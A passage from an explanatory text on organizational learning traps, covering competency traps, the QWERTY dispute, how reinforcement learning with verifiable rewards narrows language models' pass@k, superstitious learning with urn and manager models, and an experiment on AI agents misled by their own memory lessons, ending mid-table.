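Ford is an example of a firm neglecting the distant future. It became very good at making the Model T cheaply, but changing to the Model A was so difficult that it had to close its factory for a long time. Market power can have a similar effect. A firm that sets its industry's standards gets plenty of practice at shaping its surroundings and little at adapting to them. Skill at a lower level of a firm can also hide the need for change higher up. When a country cuts its military budget, a weapons manufacturer's managers may find foreign buyers for the same products. Their success makes it less urgent for the firm to consider a different strategy.

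Because organizations neglect distant places when they learn, their learning can benefit them and harm the system around them. A firm that experiments bears the losses from its own failures, while its competitors can copy its successes. Each firm may therefore do best by waiting for others to experiment, but if all of them wait, there is nothing to copy. However, a firm's rigidity can also benefit the system. When conditions change, new organizations may replace those that have specialized too far, so an economy can keep adapting even if its firms do not.

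People fail less and less often as they settle into work they are good at, and they may then expect to be just as successful at something unfamiliar. Levinthal and March add that experience is a particularly poor guide to very rare events. People who work on nuclear safety are likely to become overconfident because they seldom see a disaster. Scientists seldom make a major discovery, so they are likely to underestimate their chances of making one.

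### The disputed case of the keyboard

Levitt and March name the standard typewriter keyboard, QWERTY, as a familiar example of a competency trap. The economist Paul David had argued in 1985 that typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought them because typists knew the layout. The Dvorak layout, which its supporters considered faster, could not gain wide use.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this account in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They argued that the evidence for Dvorak was weak and that some of it came from August Dvorak, the layout's inventor. They gave more weight to a 1956 test that Earle Strong ran for the US government. Ten typists who retrained on Dvorak for four hours a day needed more than 25 days to regain their old speed. They then continued to practise while ten QWERTY typists also received extra training, and the QWERTY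 typists improved faster.

Strong's test comes closer to measuring potential than a comparison of current speeds would, because both groups received further practice. But experienced typists bring old habits to a new layout, so the test is better evidence about how hard it is to switch than about which layout a beginner should learn.

David later replied that the keyboard's history illustrates how early events can fix a standard, whether or not the standard is inferior. This supports treating QWERTY as an example of lock-in, but it doesn't establish a competency trap, which requires a better alternative.

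### Practice in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program by making actions more likely when they earn a reward, and only actions the program tries can earn one. In 2022, Evgenii Nikishin and colleagues described a "primacy bias" in programs that learned this way with neural networks. The programs fitted their early experience too closely and then learned less from later experience. Periodically resetting part of the network, while keeping the stored experience, improved their results.

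The current dispute is about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method for training language models. A model writes several answers to a problem, such as a mathematics question, and an automatic checker marks each one right or wrong. In a common version, training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If all the answers are wrong, they all score the same, so the model learns nothing from comparing them.

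Suppose a model can solve a certain problem only by an unusual approach, and 1% of its answers use that approach successfully. If it writes eight answers per round, there is a 92% chance that none is correct. Meanwhile, the model improves at other problems, where its usual approach works, and it may use the unusual one even less. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) uses a simplified model with two approaches to argue that training can commit to the wrong one before a rare correct answer appears. The paper predicts that losses will be concentrated among problems that the original model could solve only occasionally.

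### Fewer problems solved in many tries

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, started the dispute by comparing trained models with the base models they came from. They used a measure called pass@k, which is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try,

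pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the overall score is the average over all problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With a large k, the measure also detects problems that the model solves only rarely.

Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2%. Training raises the first figure to 90% and lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from 99.7% to 50%.

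Yue and colleagues found a milder form of the same pattern when they trained the model Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition mathematics problems. The table gives the model's scores on 821 other problems from the same collection.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in pass@256 came later. A comparison of six training algorithms also found little loss in some cases. The trained models' pass@256 scores ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, and a few slightly exceeded the base model's.

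Of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. A trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions. They concluded that training had made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without giving it new ways to reason.

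They suggest the base model's earlier training both helps and limits it. A language model can write so many answers that it would almost never find a correct one by chance, so it needs its existing knowledge to guide the search. But answers far from that knowledge are usually nonsense and earn no reward, which discourages the model from trying them.

Loss of variety explains only part of the result. When the researchers made the trained model's output as random as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's at large k. Having the model write 32 answers per problem during training instead of eight also helped a little. Training on solutions from a stronger model helped much more and raised pass@k above the base model's at every k they tested.

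### Whether the correct answers were lucky guesses

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k credits a correct final answer even if the reasoning is wrong. A base model with hundreds of tries may get some answers right by accident. They therefore counted a problem as solved only if the reasoning was also correct.

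On this stricter measure, a trained model with 32 billion parameters stayed ahead of its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems for every k up to 1,024. The 2025 problems are the stronger test because they appeared after the base model's training data ended, so it could not have memorized the answers. The two models were closer on easier problems, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, a test that includes many physics questions. Another AI model judged the reasoning because checking so many solutions by hand would have been too expensive. The researchers had it check each solution several times and reviewed some of the hardest cases themselves.

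Lucky guesses probably don't explain all of Yue and colleagues' findings. Yue's team also checked the models' reasoning by hand on the problems they solved least often. On a set of easier mathematics problems, the base model gave at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 problems it had answered correctly, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. On AIME 2024, the base model did so for five of six problems and the trained model for four of six. These samples are small, but the base model also overtook the trained one on programming problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

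Wen and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. If correct reasoning leads to a correct answer more often than faulty reasoning does, training will on average make correct reasoning more likely, even though the checker evaluates only the answer. This explains why accuracy improves, but narrowing can still occur, because the total probability of correct reasoning can rise while one rare but correct approach disappears.

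### Whether longer training adds new abilities

Another reply is that earlier experiments were too short and too narrow. The ProRL project trained a small model for much longer and on more kinds of task, and its developers reported that the model had learned to solve new problems. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), some of whom had worked on ProRL, examined this claim in *The Invisible Leash?* by recording which questions a model became able to solve and which it could no longer solve. They allowed up to 16,384 tries on some tasks.

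The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but lost 175 that the base model had solved. Skywork-OR1-7B, a larger model from another developer, gained 26 and lost 86. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which is larger still, gained 16 and lost 23. Testing the same model twice would also produce some gains and losses by chance, but they would be equal on average. Chance could explain the difference between 16 and 23, but not the difference between 48 and 175.

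These losses can be worth accepting. On a difficult graph-colouring task, an earlier version of the ProRL model was right 96% of the time on the first try, compared with 12% for its base model. With 2,048 tries, both solved every question. On a puzzle about counting legs, the trained model led 28% to 4% with one try but trailed 30% to 40% with 1,024. A user who wants one answer would choose the trained model for both tasks. Someone who can generate a thousand answers and check them automatically might prefer the base model for the leg-counting puzzle.

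The form of training also matters. Wu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, using the same starting model and the same problems. On Minerva, reinforcement learning gave higher accuracy with one try, 40.8% against 36.0%. With 256 tries, supervised training raised the base model's score from 63.2% to 66.9%, while reinforcement learning lowered it to 55.2%.

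*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks gains and losses separately during training. A substantial share of the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 tries became solvable. But more and more of the other problems went unsolved, so the overall score could fall even while the model was learning something new. When training used only the problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. This suggests that much of the loss comes from continuing to practise problems the model can already solve.

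Practice on solvable problems can still help with unsolved ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that long problems are hard because a model must get every step right. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, it will complete the solution less than once in 1,000 tries. At 95% per step, it will succeed in more than one in three. The model can then solve problems that were practically out of reach without learning any new kind of step.

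### Whether some loss is unavoidable

Liu (2026) proves in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* that, under certain assumptions, any gain in accuracy must reduce success on some problem. Liu treats a language model as choosing among a fixed set of strategies with probabilities that add up to 1, so using one strategy more means using another less.

Suppose one strategy solves 80% of problems and another solves the remaining 20%. If the model uses each strategy half the time, its pass@1 is 50%. Training that shifts the probabilities to 95% and 5% raises pass@1 to 77%. But the model now solves problems in the second group on only 5% of attempts, and its overall pass@10 falls from 99.9% to 88%.

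This result requires each strategy to be the only one, or nearly the only one, that works on some problems. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, the model can use it more without losing anything. Liu also assumes that every strategy has a fixed success rate on each problem. In this setup, training can change how often the model uses a strategy, but it cannot improve the strategy or add a new one. Liu's conclusion that reinforcement learning cannot widen a model's abilities therefore depends on leaving out the kind of improvement that *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* describes.

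By late 2026, researchers broadly agree that this training makes models more reliable and that it can stop them from solving some problems they used to solve occasionally. They still disagree about whether it can add more abilities than it removes. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the consensus is that training mostly makes success more frequent where a base model already succeeds, but may produce new behaviour near the limit of the model's ability. The experiments by Yue, Wen and Wu and their colleagues all used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they do not show how much narrowing occurs in the largest models.

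### How far the comparison with organizations goes

A language model in training, like an organization in a competency trap, does more of what has worked and so gets less information about the alternatives. A firm has to use a new method to become good at it, and training can reward a certain kind of solution only if the model sometimes writes it.

The firm in the example earns 60 per use when it could eventually earn almost 100, so the trap lowers the payoff the firm is trying to raise. The trained models, by contrast, usually do better on the measure that training rewards, success on a single try, but they can no longer solve certain problems even with many tries. The usual approach may be the best choice for most problems, and it becomes a handicap only on those that need a different one.

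Neglect also affects firms and language models differently. Using an old method doesn't make a firm's unused method worse, although staff may forget skills. In a language model, making one answer more likely makes other answers to the same problem less likely. Since the same network handles every problem, training on one can also change how the model approaches another. Liu proves that in an idealized version of the training, performance would not decline on any problem if each had its own model.

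Developers can also keep a copy of the base model and use it on problems that the trained model fails to solve. A firm usually has no such remedy. Ford, for example, could not recover the flexibility it had before it specialized in the Model T.

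## Superstitious learning: crediting actions for results they did not cause

In 1948 the psychologist B. F. Skinner put hungry pigeons in a cage where food arrived every 15 seconds whatever they did. Most of the birds developed a ritual, such as turning in circles or pushing their heads into a corner. Skinner thought each bird had repeated whatever it happened to be doing when the food came, which made it more likely to be doing the same thing when food came again.

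John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated Skinner's experiment in 1971 and watched the birds more closely. Shortly before the food was due, nearly all of their pigeons pecked, including those that had been doing something else when the food first came. Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that the birds were mostly doing what pigeons do when they expect food. The pigeons are therefore a doubtful example of superstition, but the process Skinner described can still mislead people, organizations and programs.

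A superstitious learner is wrong about what caused its results, even if it has recorded them all correctly. This can happen even when the learner keeps trying every option, whereas the people with the oversimplified rule about blue packages kept it because they had stopped opening those packages.

### When success hardly depends on the action

Levitt and March expect superstitious learning when a learner's judgment of its success depends little on what it did. In very good times almost any routine succeeds, so a firm becomes committed to the ones it happened to start with. In very bad times no routine succeeds, so a firm keeps replacing its routines. Both firms feel strongly that they are learning, although they can infer almost nothing about their routines from their results.

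Whether a result counts as a success depends on the target. Suppose option A pays 60 on average and option B pays 50, and both payoffs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5.

| Target | A meets it | B meets it |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | over 99.9% | 97.7% |
| 55 | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| 70 | 2.3% | under 0.1% |
| The same option's previous payoff | 50% | 50% |

A learner that sorts its results into successes and failures can easily tell the options apart if its target is 55. If the target is 40, it will classify both options as successes, and if the target is 70, it will classify both as failures.

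When the target adapts very fast, as in the last row, a firm beats its previous result half the time whether it stays with A or with B. Only the first result after a switch contains any information about which is better. A target that adapts very slowly can stay far above or far below the firm's results for years. Levitt and March add that if every firm uses its industry's average as the target, some will succeed persistently and others will fail persistently, whatever routines they try.

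Self-interest can worsen superstitious learning. Leaders tend to credit their own actions for successes and blame other people or outside forces for failures, while their opponents do the reverse. Supporters of a failed policy may decide that the organization did not pursue it vigorously enough. Companies also promote managers for good results that are sometimes due to luck (a selection effect; see "Overrating options that have been lucky"). These managers then overestimate how well they can control risks.

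### An urn with two equally good options

A simple model shows how a learner can develop a strong preference between two options that always succeed. An urn starts with one ball for option A and one for option B. In each round, the learner draws a ball at random, chooses that option, and puts the ball back. Because the choice succeeds, the learner adds another ball for the same option.

In the first round, the chance of choosing A is one half. If the learner chooses A, there are now two balls for A and one for B, so the chance of choosing A again is two thirds, and after that three quarters. The probability of choosing A three times in a row is therefore

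1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4

Choosing A twice and then B has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12. The other two orders with two A's and one B have the same probability, so the three orders together have probability 1/4. All four counts of A after three rounds, from zero to three, are equally likely.

The same holds after any number of rounds. Among n choices, the probability that exactly k are A is

[n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × [k!(n − k)! / (n + 1)!] = 1/(n + 1)

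The first bracket counts the possible orders and the second gives the probability of each one. After 100 rounds, a learner is as likely to have chosen A 100 times as 50 times. In the long run, A's share of the choices settles at a value equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. Half of all learners end up choosing one option more than 75% of the time, although the options are identical. If the learner had tossed a fair coin each round, the chance of choosing either option more than 75 times in 100 rounds would be less than one in a million.

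Early choices have the most influence. A learner that chooses A in the first round has a 75% chance of favouring A in the long run, and one that chooses A in each of the first three rounds has a 94% chance. A later choice changes the proportions in the urn much less, because the urn already holds many balls.

A learner that starts with ten balls for each option is much less vulnerable, because each success changes its habits only slightly. The chance that it ends up choosing one option more than 75% of the time falls from 50% to about 1.8%.

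The same result holds when the options sometimes fail, as long as both have the same chance of success. If both succeed half the time and the learner adds a ball only after a success, the urn fills more slowly, but the long-run share of balls has the same distribution.

If A succeeds more often than B, A's share of the balls approaches 100%, but this can be extremely slow. With success rates of 90% and 80%, each tenfold increase in the number of A balls reduces the ratio of B balls to A balls by only about 23%.

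Suppose a learner has chosen A 80 times and B 20 times, and every choice succeeded. It remembers four times as many successes with A and treats this as strong evidence that A is better. Dividing successes by attempts would show that both options succeeded every time. Preferring A does no harm while the options are equally good, but it becomes harmful if A requires more resources, or if conditions get harder and A turns out to be worse.

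### Changing things faster than noise allows

A learner can also misjudge what caused a result by changing too much, too quickly. In *Adaptive Coordination of a Learning Team*, Lounamaa and March (1987) modelled two team members, who each revised their beliefs about the other from experience, and a coordinator, who adjusted how they worked together. Learning improved the team's performance, but it was often confused by biased explanations of results, mistaken perceptions of what had happened, and everyone learning at once. Lounamaa and March suggest learning more slowly, making fewer changes at the same time, and adjusting the size of each change.

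To see why this advice can help, suppose a factory's monthly output varies by chance with a standard deviation of 10. The manager makes a change that raises average output, then compares the averages before and after the change.

| True improvement | Months before and months after | Chance that output looks better after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 56% |
| 2 | 25 | 76% |
| 2 | 100 | 92% |
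| 10 | 1 | 76% |
| 10 | 4 | 92% |

A manager who judges each small change after a month will keep 56% of those that help and 44% of those that do equal harm. This is barely better than tossing a coin, which is why Levitt and March expect frequent small changes to produce random drift instead of improvement. Making a change five times as large improves reliability as much as collecting 25 times as much data, but a large change also does more damage if it is harmful.

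Waiting does not help if another change happens at the same time. Suppose the production department introduces a method that adds 3 to monthly profit, while the sales department introduces one that subtracts 5. Profit falls by 2. Both departments may conclude that their own change failed, and so production will abandon a good method.

Levinthal and March see dividing a firm into departments partly as a way to avoid this confusion. Each department experiments within its own area, and stocks of goods or money between departments absorb disturbances. But a large stock of half-finished parts also hides that one department is producing faulty ones. Linking departments closely makes problems visible sooner but their causes harder to trace, so the better arrangement depends on how often errors occur and how hard they are to diagnose.

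Slow learning also has drawbacks. Albert (2025), in *Rapid Learning and Adaptive Search in Complex Environments*, simulated managers who searched among many alternatives and either underestimated or overestimated the noise in their results. Those who underestimated it changed their minds quickly and adopted more bad alternatives early on. But they also experimented more, corrected many of these mistakes, and in complex environments did better than learners who judged the noise accurately. Managers who overestimated the noise did well only when there was less to search through. Slow learning therefore seems more useful for judging a few known changes than for finding a good one.

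### Confidence from past acquisitions

Superstitious learning can easily arise in company takeovers. Managers make many connected decisions in a short time, and the company they buy is often absorbed into their own, which makes the deal's success hard to measure. Zollo (2005), in *Superstitious Learning Revisited*, argues that the difficulty of measuring success is the more basic of these two problems. Managers who can't tell whether past deals succeeded may treat the number of deals they have done as evidence of their skill. Zollo calls it a "confidence trap" when confidence grows faster than competence.

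The opposite can happen too. Zollo describes how Intel copies every detail of its existing chip factories when it builds a new one, down to the colour of the walls, because its managers are not sure what makes the factories work so well.

To look for confidence traps, Zollo surveyed large US banks in 1996 about the acquisitions they had made since the mid-1980s. The main analysis covers 167 acquisitions by 29 banks and uses five measures:

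- **Performance:** how the buyer's shares did over the three years after the deal, compared with shares in companies of similar size and valuation.
- **Past success:** the proportion of the bank's earlier acquisitions that its managers rated "OK" or "great".
- **Experience:** the number of earlier acquisitions.
- **Written knowledge:** the number of tools the bank had developed for acquisitions, such as checklists, manuals and staffing models.
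- **Variety:** how much the banks it had bought differed in profitability before the deal.

The managers' ratings barely correlated with how the shares had done (0.06). Banks whose managers rated more of their past acquisitions as successes did worse on the next one. A success rate one standard deviation higher (about 38 percentage points) was associated with a three-year return about 21 points lower.

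A fuller analysis allowed this relation to depend on the bank's experience, written knowledge and variety. The table gives its estimates for banks that are average in all three, or one standard deviation above average in one.

| Bank | Change in three-year return when past success is one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|
| Average in all three | −14 points |
| More experience (about 10 more deals) | −32 points |
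| More written knowledge (about 4 more tools) | +5 points |
| More varied experience | 0 points |

Experience alone did not significantly improve performance, and the more experience banks had, the more strongly perceived success predicted poor performance. Zollo interprets this as growing overconfidence, which banks can limit by writing down what they have learned and dealing with varied cases. A later version, *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions* (Zollo, 2009), reports the same pattern.

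Zollo considers whether the negative relation is only regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because regression to the mean would bring the result after a run of successes closer to average but would not push it below average.

There are better reasons for caution. The study did not measure confidence, so overconfidence is an inference from the returns. The share price reflects everything a bank does, and it may already have included a successful buyer's reputation before the next deal. Managers rated old acquisitions in 1996, when they knew how later ones had gone. Many of the 167 deals involved the same banks in overlapping three-year periods, so they provide less independent evidence than 167 unrelated deals would.

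Good management could also explain the results on written knowledge. Well-run banks may both write more manuals and handle acquisitions better. If so, a badly run bank would gain little from writing a manual.

### Blaming circumstances for one's own mistakes

Some learners misread their results because they never question a false belief they started with. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, study an agent that overestimates its ability and never doubts that estimate, but updates its other beliefs by Bayes' rule. The agent therefore blames disappointing results on its circumstances. It then adjusts its behaviour to suit what it wrongly believes about them, which makes its results worse.

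In one version of their model, average output is

a + φ − L(e − φ)

where a is the agent's ability, φ (phi) is the quality of its circumstances, and e is its action. The best action is the one that matches the circumstances, e = φ, and L is the loss from missing it.

Suppose a manager decides how much freedom to give a team, and a better team deserves more. The manager's ability and the team's quality are both 50, so the best choice of freedom is also 50 and yields an output of 100. The manager judges the team correctly at first but is certain of having an ability of 60. For the loss, take

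L(x) = 0.75 × (√(144 + x²) − 12)

This function meets the model's conditions because it is zero when the action is right, penalizes too much and too little freedom equally, and has a slope that stays below 1. The more familiar squared loss would break the last condition, and a manager who was overconfident enough would then have no belief at which expectations matched the results.

The table is for a manager who keeps each level of freedom long enough for chance to average out, finds the team quality that would explain the output, and then adjusts the level.

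| Stage | Freedom given | Output the manager expects | Actual output | New estimate of the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 110.0 | 100.0 | 41.9 |
| 2 | 41.9 | 101.9 | 98.1 | 38.5 |
| 3 | 38.5 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 36.6 |
| 4 | 36.6 | 96.6 | 95.5 | 35.6 |
| In the long run | 34.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 34.0 |

At the start, the manager does everything right and gets the best possible output, but is disappointed because it is not 110. The manager attributes the shortfall entirely to the team being worse than expected, and so reduces the team's freedom. This lowers output, which seems to confirm that the team is poor. The decline stops only when expected and actual output are both 94.

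If company rules had fixed freedom at 50, the manager would still have underestimated the team, at 41.9, but output would have stayed at 100. Being able to act on what it learns hurts this agent. Heidhues and colleagues prove that this holds generally when the agent begins near the best action and either ability and circumstances affect the best action in opposite ways or ability hardly affects it.

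Raising the stakes makes the error worse. If the 0.75 in the loss function becomes 0.9, so that every mistake causes a larger loss, the manager's estimate of the team falls to 29.1 and output falls to 89.1. The estimate becomes less accurate even though accuracy matters more, because the manager treats larger losses as more evidence against the team.

An agent that underestimates itself loses much less than one that overestimates itself. A manager who is certain of having an ability of 40 is surprised by an output of 100, concludes that the team is excellent, and gives it too much freedom. The resulting losses reduce some of this optimism. The manager's estimate of the team settles at 58.1 and output at 98.1.

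Overconfidence can also make people quit too soon. Suppose the manager could move to another job that reliably yields 97. After the third stage, the manager thinks the current team can produce at most 96.6 and leaves, although the team could produce 100.

Misplaced blame does no lasting harm if the best action depends only on the sum of ability and circumstances. For example, an employee deciding how hard to work on a joint project may overrate their own contribution and underrate a colleague's by the same amount. They still get the total right, so they choose the right amount of effort.

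In the long run, the manager has no obvious reason for doubt, because average output and the random variation around it both match expectations. Game theorists call a similar situation a self-confirming equilibrium, which Drew Fudenberg and David Levine defined in 1993. Each player's beliefs fit everything that player observes but may be wrong about what would happen if the player acted differently.

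The manager is badly wrong about what a different action would do. The manager expects that returning freedom to 50 would reduce output to 88, but it would raise output to 100. If the manager kept trying both levels, the results at 34 would imply a team quality of 34, and those at 50 a quality of 41.9. No single estimate of team quality could explain both, which might finally lead the manager to doubt their own ability. Random assignment, discussed in "Corrections to what the agent tries", can supply this variation.

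Laboratory evidence supports the basic mechanism. In *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, overconfident participants formed increasingly mistaken beliefs about their circumstances. Letting them experiment and gather new information did not help, and in some cases made their beliefs less accurate. This fits the theory, in which an agent uses the same false belief to choose its experiments and to interpret the results.

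### Lessons that language models write for themselves

Many AI agents keep written lessons from their past work. After a task, a language model reads the record of what happened and writes advice, which the agent reads at the start of a later session. This way, a single piece of bad luck can become a lasting rule.

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this with 256 invented settings, or "worlds". Each has a routine task, such as exporting sales records, and two tools that do the same job at the same cost. A log shows how each tool did in its last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool succeeded in 80% to 93% of them and the worse one in 50% to 70%. In a sample world, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145. One more failure would lower the better tool's success rate only from 84.2% to 83.8%.

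The test had three steps:

1. In a scripted run, an agent used either the better or the worse tool, and the experimenter decided whether it succeeded or hit a temporary error.
2. A language model read this run and wrote a lesson. It followed instructions adapted from ReasoningBank, a published memory system that has one instruction for successes and another for failures.
3. A new session of the same model saw the log, the result of the previous run and one item from memory. It then named the tool it would use first in the next run.

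The memory item was the lesson from that run, a lesson from a run with the same tool but the opposite result, an irrelevant note, or an unexplained order to use the worse tool. Nakayashiki published the design and the planned analysis before the main test, in which 11 models gave 90,084 valid answers. The table shows how often the models chose the worse tool.

| Item in memory | After a chance failure of the better tool | After a lucky success of the worse tool |
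|---|---|---|
| Lesson from that run | 11.6% | 0.4% |
| Lesson from the opposite result | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Irrelevant note | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Order to use the worse tool | 17.6% | 12.0% |

Models that saw the failure along with an irrelevant note chose the worse tool only 0.4% of the time. Models that read the lesson but learned that the better tool had just succeeded chose the worse tool 0.2% of the time. It took both the lesson and news of the failure to change the models' choices. However, no model received a memory item that merely recorded the failure, so the lesson's advice may have mattered less than its second mention of the failure.

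Unlike learners in the hot stove effect, the models in this test had a long record of both tools. They didn't need to try the worse tool to find out how good it was, so missing information can't explain their mistake.

In half the worlds, the log included a note that failures were independent one-off events, so a recent failure gave no reason to switch tools. The lesson's effect was about 4 percentage points in those worlds and about 18 points in the other half, where the log had no such note. Without that note, a model might reasonably suspect that the better tool was still broken. But the lesson contained no new observation about the tool, so it should not have strengthened that suspicion.

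### Why lucky successes had less effect

Lucky successes with the worse tool did not measurably lead the 11 models to favor it, whereas the urn learner comes to favor whichever option it tries first. Lessons from these successes changed how often the models chose the worse tool by about 0.2 percentage points, and the statistical analysis rules out an average effect larger than about half a point.

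Nakayashiki suggests that the wording of ReasoningBank's instructions may explain the difference. After a failure, the instruction tells the model to consider why the run failed and how to prevent similar failures, which presupposes that the agent did something wrong. When the worse tool succeeds, the model can still see in the log that the other tool is better. The scripts may also have contributed, because the agent gave a reason when it picked the better tool but none when it picked the worse one.

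The finding covers a single lucky run with a detailed log available. The urn learner has no log, and each success strengthens its habit, so the experiment doesn't show that repeated lucky successes would be harmless to an AI agent.

### Differences between models

Models varied widely around the 11.6% average. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after the better one had failed, whether they had read their own lesson or the irrelevant note. The effect was about 5 percentage points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 3 for GPT-6 Luna. For the other six models it was between 10 and 35 points, and it was largest for Qwen 3.8 Max.

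Each model read only lessons it had written itself, so a resistant model may write better lessons, read them more critically, or both. In one lesson, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that a single failure was to be expected and "does not show the selection was wrong". Whether a model mentioned the worse tool in its lessons did not explain the difference. Claude Opus 5.5 named it in 67% of its lessons after a chance failure and never chose it, while Grok 4.7 named it in none and chose it 10.5% of the time.

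Three of the lessons that misled their readers show another way this mistake can arise. Each was advice to switch to the other tool if an error occurred during a run. This can be a sound way to recover from an error, but the model applied it to the first choice of the next run, before anything had gone wrong. Nakayashiki did not count how often this happened.

Kimi K3 never followed the unexplained order to use the worse tool, and Grok 4.7 followed it in only 4 of 1,024 cases, but both were still misled by lessons they had written themselves. A developer who tested an agent's memory only by planting false orders in it would have missed this problem in both models.

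### Two changes to the writing instructions

Nakayashiki also tested two ways to make the lessons less dependent on luck. One was to add three sentences to ReasoningBank's instructions, directing the model to judge whether the decision was sound given what the agent knew beforehand, and to recommend something different only if it was not. With this addition, the rate at which agents chose the worse tool after a chance failure fell from 11.6% to 7.5% across all 11 models.

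The other change replaced the separate instructions for success and failure with a single one, which also told the model to say so if nothing needed to change. This reduced the rate to 3.1%. The experiment combined two changes, so it cannot show which helped more.

The table gives the rates for the six models that were most affected.

| Model | Original instructions | Added note on decision quality | Single instruction | Irrelevant note |
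|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |

The note clearly helped three of the six models and the single instruction helped five. Neither clearly helped Mistral Large 4. Grok 4.7 did better with the note, while Qwen 3.8 Max did far better with the single instruction. A developer would therefore have to test a change on the model that will use it.

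These rates come from an invented task with two possible answers, in which a model reads a single lesson once. Real agents collect many lessons, and later ones might correct or repeat an unlucky one. These agents may also lack a reliable log to check a lesson against, which could make them easier to mislead.

The experiment also does not show what drawbacks the remedies would have. Every failure in it was temporary, so ignoring the failure was always the right response. The first failure of a tool that is really broken looks much the same, and an agent that has learned to write that nothing needs to change may take longer to notice that the tool is broken.

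## Overrating options that have been lucky

The bias described so far makes an agent underrate its options, but an agent can also overrate them. A product that wins a market test often sells less than the test predicted, and an investment fund picked for its record often does worse afterwards. Both errors can occur in the same data. The theorems about underrating do not cover an agent that stops collecting data when the results look good or picks the option that looks best. Shin and colleagues proved that both practices push estimates upwards.

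The earlier example with options A and B contains both errors. A gives an average reward of 4 and B gives an average of 6. The agent tries each once, repeats the one that gave the larger reward, and then names the option it rates higher.

| First payoff from B | Favourite after round 3 | Its expected estimate | Its true average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | B | 8 | 6 |

The two rows are equally likely, so the favourite's estimate averages 6 while its true value averages 5. The agent therefore overrates its favourite by 1 on average, even though the expected estimate of B across all agents is 1 too low. Both can be true because the agents that badly underrate B choose A instead.

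Shin and colleagues warn that an analyst who knows only about the negative bias may trust the leading option's average too much. For lil'UCB, an algorithm that searches for the best option and stops once it seems to have found it, they prove that the chosen option's observed average is too high in expectation.

### Stopping at the first success

Suppose an engineer tests a device that works half the time, stops at the first success, and reports the success rate so far.

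| Trials until the first success | Probability | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 100% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 50% |
| 3 | 1/8 | 33% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 25% |

Multiplying each rate by its probability and continuing the series gives an expected report of 69.3%, so the bias is about +0.19. For a true success rate μ, Shin and colleagues give

bias = μ × ln(1/μ) / (1 − μ) − μ

where ln is the natural logarithm. Rare successes lead to the greatest exaggeration relative to the truth. If the device works 10% of the time, the average report is 25.6%, and if it works 1% of the time, the average report is 4.7%.

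The covariance formula for the bias still applies, but the bias has the opposite sign because a good result now ends the trials, so high averages tend to come from small samples. The pooled payoffs are still a fair sample, and a thousand such engineers would record about 1,000 successes in 2,000 trials.

Estimates can be too high on average but too low for the options the agent rejects. Suppose the engineer approves the device at the first success but gives up after three failures. The average report is then 66.7%, which is still too high. The average is 76.2% among devices the engineer approves and zero among those the engineer rejects, although all of them work half the time. *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas, 2020) discusses a company that tests prototypes this way. The rejected prototypes tend to be better than they looked, but managers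 who have heard that such tests exaggerate may conclude that those prototypes are even worse than they looked.

### Picking the best of many

An agent can also overrate its choice when it measures every option equally often. Suppose ten options are equally good, and the agent measures each one once with a normally distributed error. The option with the highest measurement is then the one with the highest error, which is almost certainly positive and averages 1.54 standard deviations.

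| Number of equal options | Average overestimate of the winner, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
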